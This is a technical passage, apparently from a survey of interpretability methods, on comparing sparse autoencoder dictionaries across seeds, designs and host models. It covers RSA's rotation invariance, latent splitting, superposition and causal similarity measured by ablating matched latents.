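| A: 90° | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

None of the cosine similarities between A's decoder directions and B's is positive. Latents in most SAEs take only non-negative values, so, ignoring the decoder bias, A can reconstruct only activations that point between 0 and 90 degrees, and B only those between 180 and 270. The only activation both can reconstruct is zero.

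RSA misses this because it depends only on the inner products within each space, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves for Euclidean distances and Spearman's correlation. Two sets of vectors have the same inner products exactly when a rotation or reflection turns one into the other, a classical result used in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026). A Spearman score of 1 requires even less, since only the order of the distances has to match.

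Between host models, ignoring rotations is an advantage. Take a layer with activation $x$ and a next layer that computes $Wx$. If we rotate every activation to $Rx$ and change the next layer's weights to $WR^\top$, the result is

$$(WR^\top)(Rx) = Wx,$$

so the model behaves exactly as before. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give this freedom as the reason for wanting a measure that ignores rotations.

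Whether a similarity score can ignore rotations depends on where the SAE sits. Inside a feedforward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations first would change the result. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that if two networks solve a hard task with no spare neurons and match up to a linear map at two successive layers, their neurons must also match one by one at the first of those layers. The paper finds that in a Transformer, this holds within the attention and feedforward parts but not in the residual stream. Ignoring rotations is therefore easiest to justify for SAEs trained on the residual stream.

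Two SAEs trained on the same host model share its later layers, which respond differently to different directions. Rotating a dictionary changes how its latents affect those layers but leaves the RSA score unchanged, so RSA discards useful information. Reporting the average maximum cosine alongside the RSA score would expose the problem in the example above, but reporting PW-MCC would not, because it ignores the sign.

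RSA on codes has the same problem, since rotating the codes doesn't change the score. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduced a measure that avoids this because it is sensitive to rotation, though not to the order of the neurons.

They also show that nearest-neighbour matching can give high scores to dictionaries of different sizes, so a large enough dictionary can look similar to almost anything. Suppose X and Y have three latents each and nothing in common, and Z has six latents, one copy of each latent in X and Y. Nearest-neighbour matching by firing gives X and Y a score of 0 with each other, but a score of 1 with Z. Under soft matching, each latent in X has a third of the weight and its copy in Z has only a sixth, so half of the weight has to go to unrelated latents and the score is 0.5.

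### Accurate reconstructions look alike

RSA on reconstructions gives high scores because accurate SAEs on the same host model reproduce nearly the same distances between activations. If an SAE reconstructs activation $x_i$ with an error of length $\epsilon_i$, the distance between its reconstructions of tokens $i$ and $j$ differs from the true distance by at most $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_j$.

How close the score gets to 1 depends on the accuracy. Suppose that activations vary equally in all directions, that both SAEs explain a fraction $v$ of the variance in each direction, and that their errors are unrelated. Using inner products and Pearson correlation, the score is then about

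$$\frac{v^4}{v^2} = v^2,$$

which is 0.98 when the SAEs explain 99% of the variance and 0.81 when they explain 90%. Real scores should usually be higher. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, SAEs tend to reconstruct the strongest directions best, and two SAEs often miss the same things.

The latents don't appear in this formula, so the earlier example of two unmatched sets of three directions in a plane would still score 1. A low score on reconstructions would mainly show that at least one of the SAEs is inaccurate.

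### Splitting and repeated latents

Errors in the other direction are easiest to see in code space. Suppose dictionary A has the latents "animal" and "vehicle", and dictionary B has "dog", "cat" and "vehicle". A latent has the value 1 when it fires. The inputs are a dog, a cat, a car and a bus.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog–cat | 0 | 1.41 |
| Car–bus | 0 | 0 |
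| Each of the four animal–vehicle pairs | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The dictionaries agree on five of the six distances, but the RSA score is only 0.63. Only B can distinguish dogs from cats, so a score below 1 is reasonable. But B also contains everything A does, since adding its "dog" and "cat" latents gives "animal", and the score doesn't reflect this.

Other ways of dividing the same inputs give very different results:

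| B's latents | RSA with A | Linear CKA with A |
|---|---|---|
| Animal, vehicle | 1 | 1 |
| Animal, dog, cat, vehicle | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Dog, cat, vehicle | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Dog, cat, car, bus | undefined | 0.58 |

Most of the drop in the score comes from losing the general latent "animal". Adding narrow latents lowers the score only slightly as long as B keeps the general one. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general latents alongside specific ones, so they might score higher against a small dictionary for this reason alone. In the last row, all of B's distances are equal, so they can't be ranked and the RSA score is undefined.

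Repeated latents can also distort the score. Suppose two dictionaries have the features "red" and "vehicle", and the inputs are a red car, a grey car, a red apple and a green apple. One dictionary has four copies of its "red" latent and the other has four copies of "vehicle". Two objects are far apart in the first dictionary mainly if only one of them is red, and in the second mainly if only one is a vehicle. The RSA score is 0.5, even though both dictionaries have the same two features. A single latent with values twice as large has the same effect as four copies, because distances depend on squared values.

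Yamins and Nayebi show that duplicated neurons can make the RDMs of two networks arbitrarily different even when their neurons represent the same things. Linear regression from one network to the other avoids this problem because it can reweight the copies. Yamins and Nayebi split each table of similarities into a core part that the task requires and a redundant part, and describe ways to remove the redundant part before computing RSA. With SAE codes, one could merge latents that always fire together and rescale each latent to the same average strength. Copies affect RSA on paired decoder directions less, since filtering out shared partners removes most of them.

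Host models can also represent some features more strongly than others, which affects similarity scores. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks trained to output pairs of features of varying difficulty. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd, each over two sets of inputs, looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only simple linear features. Features that are easy to compute can dominate the distances, so RSA can miss a harder computation that two networks share.

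### The same circle with different latents

Latents that divide up a continuous quantity, like the temperature latents in the earlier example that peak at different degrees, can lower the score without any splitting or repetition. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth analyse the same situation for a cyclic quantity, such as the time of day.

Suppose dictionaries A and B each have four latents and represent the time of day as a point on a circle. A's latents peak at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00, and B's peak at 3:00, 9:00, 15:00 and 21:00. Each latent's activation is the cosine of the angle between the current time and its peak on a 24-hour dial, with negative values set to zero. At noon, A has one active latent with the value 1, while B has two with the value 0.71. Both dictionaries reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, but the RSA score between their codes is 0.72 for eight inputs spaced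 three hours apart.

The disagreement is only over times six hours apart. Noon and 18:00 share an active latent in B but not in A, while 15:00 and 21:00 share one in A but not in B.

The score also depends on the choice of inputs. With only midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00, all of A's distances are equal, so the RSA score is undefined. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth warn that a particular set of inputs can hide or exaggerate such differences. They also found that continued training can make the peaks drift around the circle, which changes the similarity matrix but not performance on the task. The same effect appeared in networks trained on images without being given the circular structure.

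The two codes are interchangeable only for tasks that treat all times alike. Only A has a latent for noon, so the lower score would reflect a real difference if the host model's task depended on recognising noon.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) finds a more general version of this problem in networks without nonlinear functions. A network with two layers of weights computes $W_2W_1x$, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

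$$W_2W_1 = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1).$$

The network's middle layer can have almost any set of distances between its representations without changing what the network computes. When the weights moved at random among solutions that compute the same function, the RSA scores fluctuated unpredictably. Two kinds of solution that were more constrained each had a unique table of similarities, so comparisons within one kind were stable. But the two tables differed, so networks of different kinds didn't match perfectly even when they computed the same function. Similarly, each SAE design could give a reproducible layout that differs from those of other designs.

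### How superposition hides shared features

In all these examples, the codes or directions come from an SAE. When researchers apply RSA to the host models' raw activations instead, superposition can hide shared features. Liu and colleagues calculated the size of this effect.

Suppose two models represent the same $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, with $m$ smaller than $n$. For an input whose features have the strengths $f$, the activations are $M_af$ in the first model and $M_bf$ in the second. The columns of $M_a$ and $M_b$ are the directions of the features. In the first model, the inner product between the activations for inputs $i$ and $j$ is

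$$(M_af_i)^\top(M_af_j) = f_i^\top G_a f_j, \qquad G_a = M_a^\top M_a.$$

The Gram matrix $G_a$ contains the inner products between the first model's feature directions, so it describes how that model packs its features. $G_b$ is the second model's Gram matrix.

Liu and colleagues assume that the features are uncorrelated, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Then the average of $f_jf_j^\top$ is the identity matrix $I$, and the covariance between the two models' inner products is

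$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_i^\top G_af_j)(f_j^\top G_bf_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i^\top G_a\,I\,G_bf_i\big] = \operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b).$$

Setting both matrices to $G_a$ or to $G_b$ gives the two variances. With enough inputs, RSA based on inner products and Pearson correlation therefore approaches

$$\text{RSA} \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(G_a^2)\,\operatorname{tr}(G_b^2)}}.$$

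The features themselves have dropped out, and the score depends only on how the two models arrange them.

If the entries of $M_a$ and $M_b$ are independent Gaussian values with variance 1, $\operatorname{tr}(G_aG_b)$ averages $m^2n$ and $\operatorname{tr}(G_a^2)$ averages $mn(m+n+1)$. The expected score is approximately

$$\frac{m^2n}{mn(m+n+1)} = \frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, this is 0.09. For 16,384 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it is 0.12.

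The models may still have the features despite the low score. If only $k$ of the $n$ features are active at a time, recovering them takes on the order of $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions. For 8 active features out of 1,000, this is about 39. The exact number depends on an unknown constant factor, but 100 dimensions may well be enough. In simulations with 1,000 features, Liu and colleagues found that RSA, CKA and regression scores all fell as the number of dimensions fell, closely following the theory. Scores were well below 1 even with enough dimensions that the features should have been recoverable.

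Real models probably don't pack their features at random, which should make the effect smaller. If two models place related features close together, $G_a$ and $G_b$ share some structure. Features in real text are also correlated. The figures of 0.09 and 0.12 therefore illustrate how large the effect could be, and aren't predictions for particular models.

### Decoder directions depend on the packing too

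An SAE doesn't remove this problem if RSA compares its decoder directions. Suppose two models each represent "dog", "cat", "car" and "bus" in a plane, as four directions spaced 90 degrees apart. In the first model, "dog" is opposite "cat" and "car" is opposite "bus". In the second, "dog" is opposite "car" and "cat" is opposite "bus". If the features are rare and independent, opposite features almost never occur together, and an SAE with these four decoder directions recovers nearly every code exactly.

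| What RSA compares | Score |
|---|---|
| Activations (from the formula above) | 0.5 |
| Decoder directions | −0.5 |
| Codes | 1 |

Both models have the same features, but only their codes show this. The score for decoder directions is even lower than the score for activations because it compares only the inner products between different features and leaves out the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where the two models agree.

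If two models packed the same features independently and at random, RSA on perfectly matched decoder directions would average about zero. The score of 0.195 from Lan and colleagues for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B is therefore evidence that the two models arrange their matched latents in partly similar ways. The models could share many more features than this score seems to suggest, because it doesn't estimate how many they share.

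### Models that share less can score higher

If superposition lowered all scores equally, researchers could still use them to rank pairs of models. But the effect depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose each model has $l$ features and shares a fraction $u$ of them with the other. For random packing, the same calculation gives an expected score of about

$$u\sqrt{\frac{m_a\,m_b}{(m_a+l+1)(m_b+l+1)}}.$$

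A model that shares fewer features with a reference model can get a higher similarity score than one that shares more. For example, if the reference model has 1,000 features in 300 dimensions, a model with all the same features in 100 dimensions has an expected score of 0.145. A model that shares only 70% of the features but has 300 dimensions has an expected score of 0.161.

Liu and colleagues found in simulations that a pair of models sharing more features can score lower than a pair sharing fewer. They fixed one model's size, varied the other's by a factor of three, and measured similarity with linear CKA, which has the same theoretical value as RSA here. When both sizes were fixed, more shared features always meant a higher score. The order became unreliable only when they compared pairs with different amounts of compression. They suggest this could help explain why larger models often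 look more alike, since a larger model can spread the same features over more dimensions.

### Do SAE codes recover the similarity?

Liu and colleagues recommend extracting the features first and comparing those. They tested this on artificial activations with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. One TopK SAE learned directly from the true feature values, and another learned only from the activations, as an SAE on a real model would. Comparing the SAEs' codes recovered similarity that superposition had hidden in the activations.

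The first SAE shows that the information was present, but nobody has the true feature values for a real model. The second is more realistic, although it had exactly as many latents as there were features, and its $k$ equaled the true number of active features. Liu and colleagues measured recovery with linear regression instead of RSA. Regression can predict a code well even if each latent in one SAE corresponds to a mixture of latents in the other, so a high value doesn't show that individual latents match.

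The next experiment compared two pretrained vision models, DINO, trained on images alone, and CLIP, trained on images with captions. It covered 630 pairs of layers in both directions, using 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Latents from the two models generally predicted each other better than the raw activations did.

However, Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs in each comparison jointly. Leaving out biases, the loss was

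$$\sum_{i,j\in\{a,b\}} \big\lVert x^i - W^i_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W^j_{\text{enc}}\,x^j\big)\big\rVert^2.$$

Two of the four terms require the code from one model to reconstruct the other's activations, which rewards codes for carrying information that the models share. The raw activations had no such training, and the regression between them is linear, while the SAE encoders are nonlinear. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a more flexible mapping between the models. Testing on new images rules out simple memorisation but not this explanation.

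This kind of loss also does not guarantee that individual latents agree. In tests by Ognev and colleagues, the median correlation for USAE was zero.

The latest version's abstract also mentions language models, but the paper's experiments on trained networks cover only vision models, as noted in its limitations section. The theorem concerns RSA, while the evidence from trained networks comes from regression on jointly trained vision SAEs.

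### Separately trained SAEs give mixed results

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained a separate SAE for each network, which avoids the problem of joint training. They mainly used soft matching, which is also sensitive to how networks distribute features across neurons. If a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in the other network responds equally to $n$ uncorrelated features including that one, their correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features.

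Longon and colleagues first tested small networks that had to store up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Networks trained from different seeds packed their shared features differently, and almost no neuron's mix of features correlated above 0.5 with that of its best match. Replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the soft matching score sharply in the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score in the networks with 8 neurons, possibly because the two networks had stored fewer of the same features. Longon and colleagues also replaced one trained SAE with a randomly initialised one of the same size to check whether more units and sparser activity were enough to raise the score.

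They then compared image classifiers trained from two seeds, using a ResNet50 and a vision Transformer.

| Network | Layer | Soft matching with SAE latents instead of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Intermediate | Lower |
| ResNet50 | Deep | Higher |
| Vision Transformer | Intermediate | Higher |
| Vision Transformer | Deep | Higher, with a larger gain |

Longon and colleagues suggest that intermediate layers of ResNet50 contain simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweigh its benefits. This would fit the pattern, but they couldn't check it, because nobody knows the true features of these networks. They also acknowledge that the SAEs might have created new representations instead of separating existing features.

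The regression results conflict more directly with those of Liu and colleagues. In most cases, latents from one network predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Latents also improved predictions of human brain responses to images, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision Transformer. But when Longon and colleagues used latents as both predictors and targets, regression scores were lower than with neurons in every case except the largest of the small networks. They think the errors of the two SAEs add up, and that the extra latents introduce redundant dimensions that are hard to predict.

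Liu and colleagues found the opposite with jointly trained SAEs. The training method may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different networks. One could test this by training SAEs both jointly and separately on the same pair of models, then computing both RSA and regression on their codes. Longon and colleagues did not test RSA and list extending their theory to it as future work.

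## Do matched features have the same effect in the model?

Researchers edit a host model by removing or amplifying a latent's contribution to the activation. If removing a sarcasm latent makes a model take jokes literally, they would like to know whether removing its match in another SAE does the same. It may not, even if the two latents' directions have a high cosine similarity, because the latents may fire on different tokens and removing a latent changes nothing where it doesn't fire. Latents that fire on the same tokens may also have different effects, because they may add different directions to the activation.

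Removing a latent and amplifying it can also give different results. Suppose a host model represents "hot" and "cold" as opposite directions, $g$ and $-g$, and an SAE has a latent with the direction $g$. The latent is inactive on text about cold weather, so removing it there has no effect. But subtracting $g$ from the activation strengthens "cold", so the latent's direction can still steer that feature.

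Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found matched latents that did not fire for their features in a toy model that represented 22 features in 8 dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if a latent had a cosine of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. In a well-trained TopK SAE, 2 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present. In a poorly trained one, 17 of 22 never did. Some of these latents pointed in the opposite direction to their feature, and keeping the sign of the cosine would rule those matches out. But in the poorly trained SAE, latents also failed to fire because other latents filled the $k$ available places, which can't be detected by comparing decoder directions.

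### Causal similarity

Suvorikova and colleagues define a measure that compares effects directly. Let $F$ be the part of the host model that turns the activation $x$ into an output, such as the scores for the next token. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j = F(x - z_j d_j) - F(x),$$

and the causal similarity of two latents is the normalised agreement between their changes:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j^\top e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}.$$

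It is 1 if the two changes always point the same way with sizes in a fixed ratio, and −1 if they are always opposite.

For small contributions, $e_j$ is approximately $-z_j J d_j$. The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian, which gives the change in each output per unit of change in each entry of the activation. If $J$ is the same for every input, it can be taken out of the averages:

$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]\,(Jd_j)^\top(Jd_k)}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}\;\lVert Jd_j\rVert\,\lVert Jd_k\rVert} = \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k).$$

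Causal similarity is then the activation similarity times the cosine of the decoder directions after the rest of the model has transformed them.

Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and an activation similarity of 0.9. Their decoder cosine is 0.8, so they pass a threshold of 0.7 on both measures. If the rest of the model triples the second entry, the directions become (1, 0) and (0.8, 1.8). Their cosine falls to 0.41, and the causal similarity is 0.9 × 0.41 ≈ 0.37. If it ignores the second entry instead, the transformed directions are parallel and the causal similarity is 0.9. Even perpendicular directions can have the same effect if later layers treat them alike.

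With a constant Jacobian, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, so splitting a latent lowers causal similarity too. In the earlier example of a latent split evenly into four, each narrow latent has a causal similarity of at most 0.5 with the general one. But removing all four together would have the same effect as removing the general latent, because both subtract the same vector from every activation.

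In a real language model, the Jacobian depends on the input, so the limit no longer holds in this form. For example, if one latent fires on tokens 1 and 2, another fires on tokens 2 and 3, and all the activations are equally strong, their activation similarity is 0.5. But if the output is sensitive to their shared direction only on token 2, their effects are identical and their causal similarity is 1. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore replace activation similarity in the limit with a version that gives more weight to tokens where the output is more sensitive.

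### Removing a latent and then its match

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched latents in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each setting, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds and matched their latents one to one by decoder cosine. Sampling 128 latents from each SAE and taking their matches in the other four gave 2,560 pairs. Li removed each latent, recorded how the model's final output changed on 500 images, and then did the same with its match. The output error of a pair is

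$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum\lVert e_k - e_j\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert e_j\rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over the images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect.

This test is stricter than requiring a high causal similarity because it also compares the sizes of the effects. If the second effect is $R$ times as large as the first, expanding the square gives $\epsilon = 1 + R^2 - 2R\,s_{\text{caus}}$. A pair can pass only if its causal similarity is at least 0.87. Even with a causal similarity of 1, a pair fails if the second effect is less than half or more than one and a half times as large as the first.

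The table compares the share of pairs that pass with the share whose encoder and decoder cosines are both above 0.7.

| Host model and layer | Latents per SAE | Both cosines above 0.7 | Pass the output test | High-cosine pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% | 59% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% | 80% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% | 89% |
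| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% | 79% |

Li used the second row to develop the test, so the other three rows are better evidence. In those three, no pair passed unless both cosines were above 0.7. But about two in five high-cosine pairs at layer 6 failed.

At equal width, the share that passes in DINOv2 rises from 12% at layer 6 to 41% at layer 11, mostly because layer 11 has more high-cosine pairs. If these pairs had passed as often at layer 6 as at layer 11, the layer 6 total would still have been 16%. Depth may not be the cause, because the same sparsity penalty can produce very different codes at different layers. The layer 6 SAEs were dense, with 552 active latents per token, compared with 76 for the smaller SAEs at layer 11.

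The controls show that a pair is unlikely to pass by chance. When Li shuffled the partners among trained latents, none of 4,608 pairs passed. None passed either when the second SAE had random decoder directions that were frozen during training. Li also copied each SAE and moved its encoder rows to different latents without changing the decoder. None of these 640 pairs passed, even though every latent had a decoder cosine of 1 with its match.

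Splitting explains few of the failures. Li tried replacing the match with a group of up to eight latents, and with a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE. At layer 6, these replacements raised the number of passing pairs from 304 to at most 345. However, weighted sums can't easily correct the reverse case, in which a narrow latent in the first SAE has only a general counterpart in the second, because the general latent also fires on other inputs and a fixed weight can't turn it off for those inputs alone.

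Li could predict most outcomes without running the later layers. At the layer where the SAE sits, the same error formula becomes

$$1 + r^2 - 2r\,c\,\rho_{\text{act}},$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine and $r$ is the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The product $c\,\rho_{\text{act}}$ is the causal similarity when $J$ leaves every direction unchanged. If $c$ is 0.7, this error can't fall below $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$, however well the latents' activations agree. The usual matching threshold is therefore too low to predict that two latents are interchangeable. Li's rule based on cosines alone worked best with a decoder threshold of 0.96 and an encoder threshold of 0.71. It was wrong for 57 to 86 of the 2,560 pairs, while the error at the layer was wrong for only 23 to 34.

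Most failures thus begin with a difference in what the two latents add to the activation, and later layers rarely change the result. One exception was a pair with an error of 0.18 at the layer and 0.45 at the output, which failed again on images that Li had not used to find it. The error at the layer is still a useful filter because computing it took 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2's layer 6, while the output test took about one second.

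Only 8% of the sampled latents at layer 6 passed with their matches in all four other SAEs, compared with 58% for the smaller SAEs at layer 11. At layer 6, the latents that passed explained more variance than random sets of the same size in every SAE. This fits the weak effect of unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. The advantage over random sets was much less consistent for the smaller SAEs at layer 11.

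### Similar performance from different latents

Li's SAEs were trained on about a million distinct tokens from 4,000 images, so more data might raise the share of matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* measures the effect of training set size on language model SAEs by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference of the same design trained on 500 million.

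The smaller amounts of training data were often enough for an SAE to perform well as a whole. After 5 million tokens, one ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B preserved 99.3% of the host model's next-token performance, compared with 99.5% for its reference. The accuracy of classifying known concepts from a single latent was 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the reference. But the latents kept changing, and the share of ReLU latents with a close match in the reference rose from 28% at 5 million tokens to 47% at 50 million.

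These performance scores test much less than Li's experiment does, because each one describes a whole SAE. Two SAEs can reach the same score with different latents, just as they can reconstruct the same activations. Some of the scores are also unreliable. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found that two of the intervention tests used in the study, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, should not be used at their standard settings to evaluate SAEs. Targeted Probe Perturbation scores barely changed with the amount of data, which may be due more to the test than to the SAEs.

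The paper also proves a theorem about when two SAEs should converge on the same latents. One SAE trains on $N$ activations and the other on a random fraction $q$ of them. With every decoder direction scaled to length one, the distance between the dictionaries is

$$d_D = \min_P \lVert D - D'P\rVert_F,$$

where $P$ reorders the latents. The distance between encoders has the same form. Both distances approach zero as $N$ grows, for any fixed $q$ above zero, under four conditions:

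- Both SAEs have the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the same expected loss.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.
- Every solution with the lowest expected loss has the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their order.

The proof is that both SAEs approach a best solution, and all best solutions contain the same latents, so the SAEs approach each other. If the best matching is also unique by a clear margin, and each latent's encoder and decoder have the same partner in the ideal solution, then matching by encoder and matching by decoder give the same pairs with probability approaching 1.

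The theorem depends most on the last of its four conditions, which real SAEs may not meet. This condition fails whenever two different dictionaries are equally good, as with the three directions in a plane that can be rotated without losing accuracy. More data alone may not fix this, since the share of unstable latents in GPT-2 levelled off with longer training. The theorem also doesn't establish how large $N$ must be.

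After 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK latents, although only 2% had a close match. In one ReLU example, both methods gave the same partner at an average cosine below 0.2. One latent's description was about the word "average", and its partner's was about mathematical formatting. Both latents were numbered 2,782, and the most similar pair in the paper's examples also shared a number. These shared numbers would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from independent random weights, so they probably started from the same weights. In that case, some of the agreement comes from the shared starting weights.

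*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training made decoder directions more similar across seeds, but agreement in when latents fired and what they did improved more slowly. A rising cosine score can therefore overstate how similar the latents of two SAEs have become in function.

### Seeds, SAE designs and host models

Most tests of function compare seeds, and some compare layers or amounts of training data:

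| Work | What it tests | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Effects of removing matched latents | Seeds |
| *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* | Directions, firing and function | Seeds |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Performance of whole SAEs, directions of matched latents | Amount of training data |

Suvorikova and colleagues also compare seeds, but their main experiments use activation similarity, so they don't show how causally similar trained SAEs are. Gerasimov and colleagues describe a benchmark by anonymous authors, under review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, that compares methods for matching latents across seeds, including cosine and optimal transport methods. The benchmark evaluates each method by whether the latents it matches have similar effects when removed and can replace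 each other.

In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) replace a latent at one layer of GPT-2 or Gemma-2-2B with its match from another layer of the same model, then measure the damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. A language model rated more of their method's matches as similar in meaning than those of other methods, but their method was only competitive on the substitution test.

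None of these studies removes matched latents from two SAE designs and compares the effects. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* covers four designs but compares each only with its own reference. Li's test would work unchanged for a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE on the same layer, because the changes made through both SAEs pass through the same later layers.

Studies that compare host models have mainly tested latents specific to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken strengthened such latents in Llama and Qwen, as described earlier. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. The latents specific to one version reappeared across crosscoder seeds, but removing them had no detectable effect specific to the mathematical task, compared with removing random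 latents of similar size. Finding a latent across seeds is therefore not enough to show that it explains the behaviour being studied.

Causal similarity could also compare matched latents across host models. Two models with the same tokenizer score the same list of next tokens, so their output changes are comparable even if their activations have different numbers of dimensions. With constant Jacobians $J_A$ and $J_B$, the first-order result becomes

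$$s_{\text{caus}}(j,k) \approx \rho_{\text{act}}(j,k)\,\cos(J_A d_j,\,J_B d_k).$$

If one model's activations are rotated by $R$ and its later layers compensate, then $d_j$ becomes $Rd_j$ and $J_A$ becomes $J_A R^\top$. Their product stays the same, and so does the causal similarity. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes experiments on nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds, in which an SAE from one model reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their mean did. Multiplying by a single matrix fixed the problem, which suggests that the models' axes differed by such a rotation. Causal similarity would ignore that rotation but, unlike RSA, would still detect a dictionary rotated on its own.
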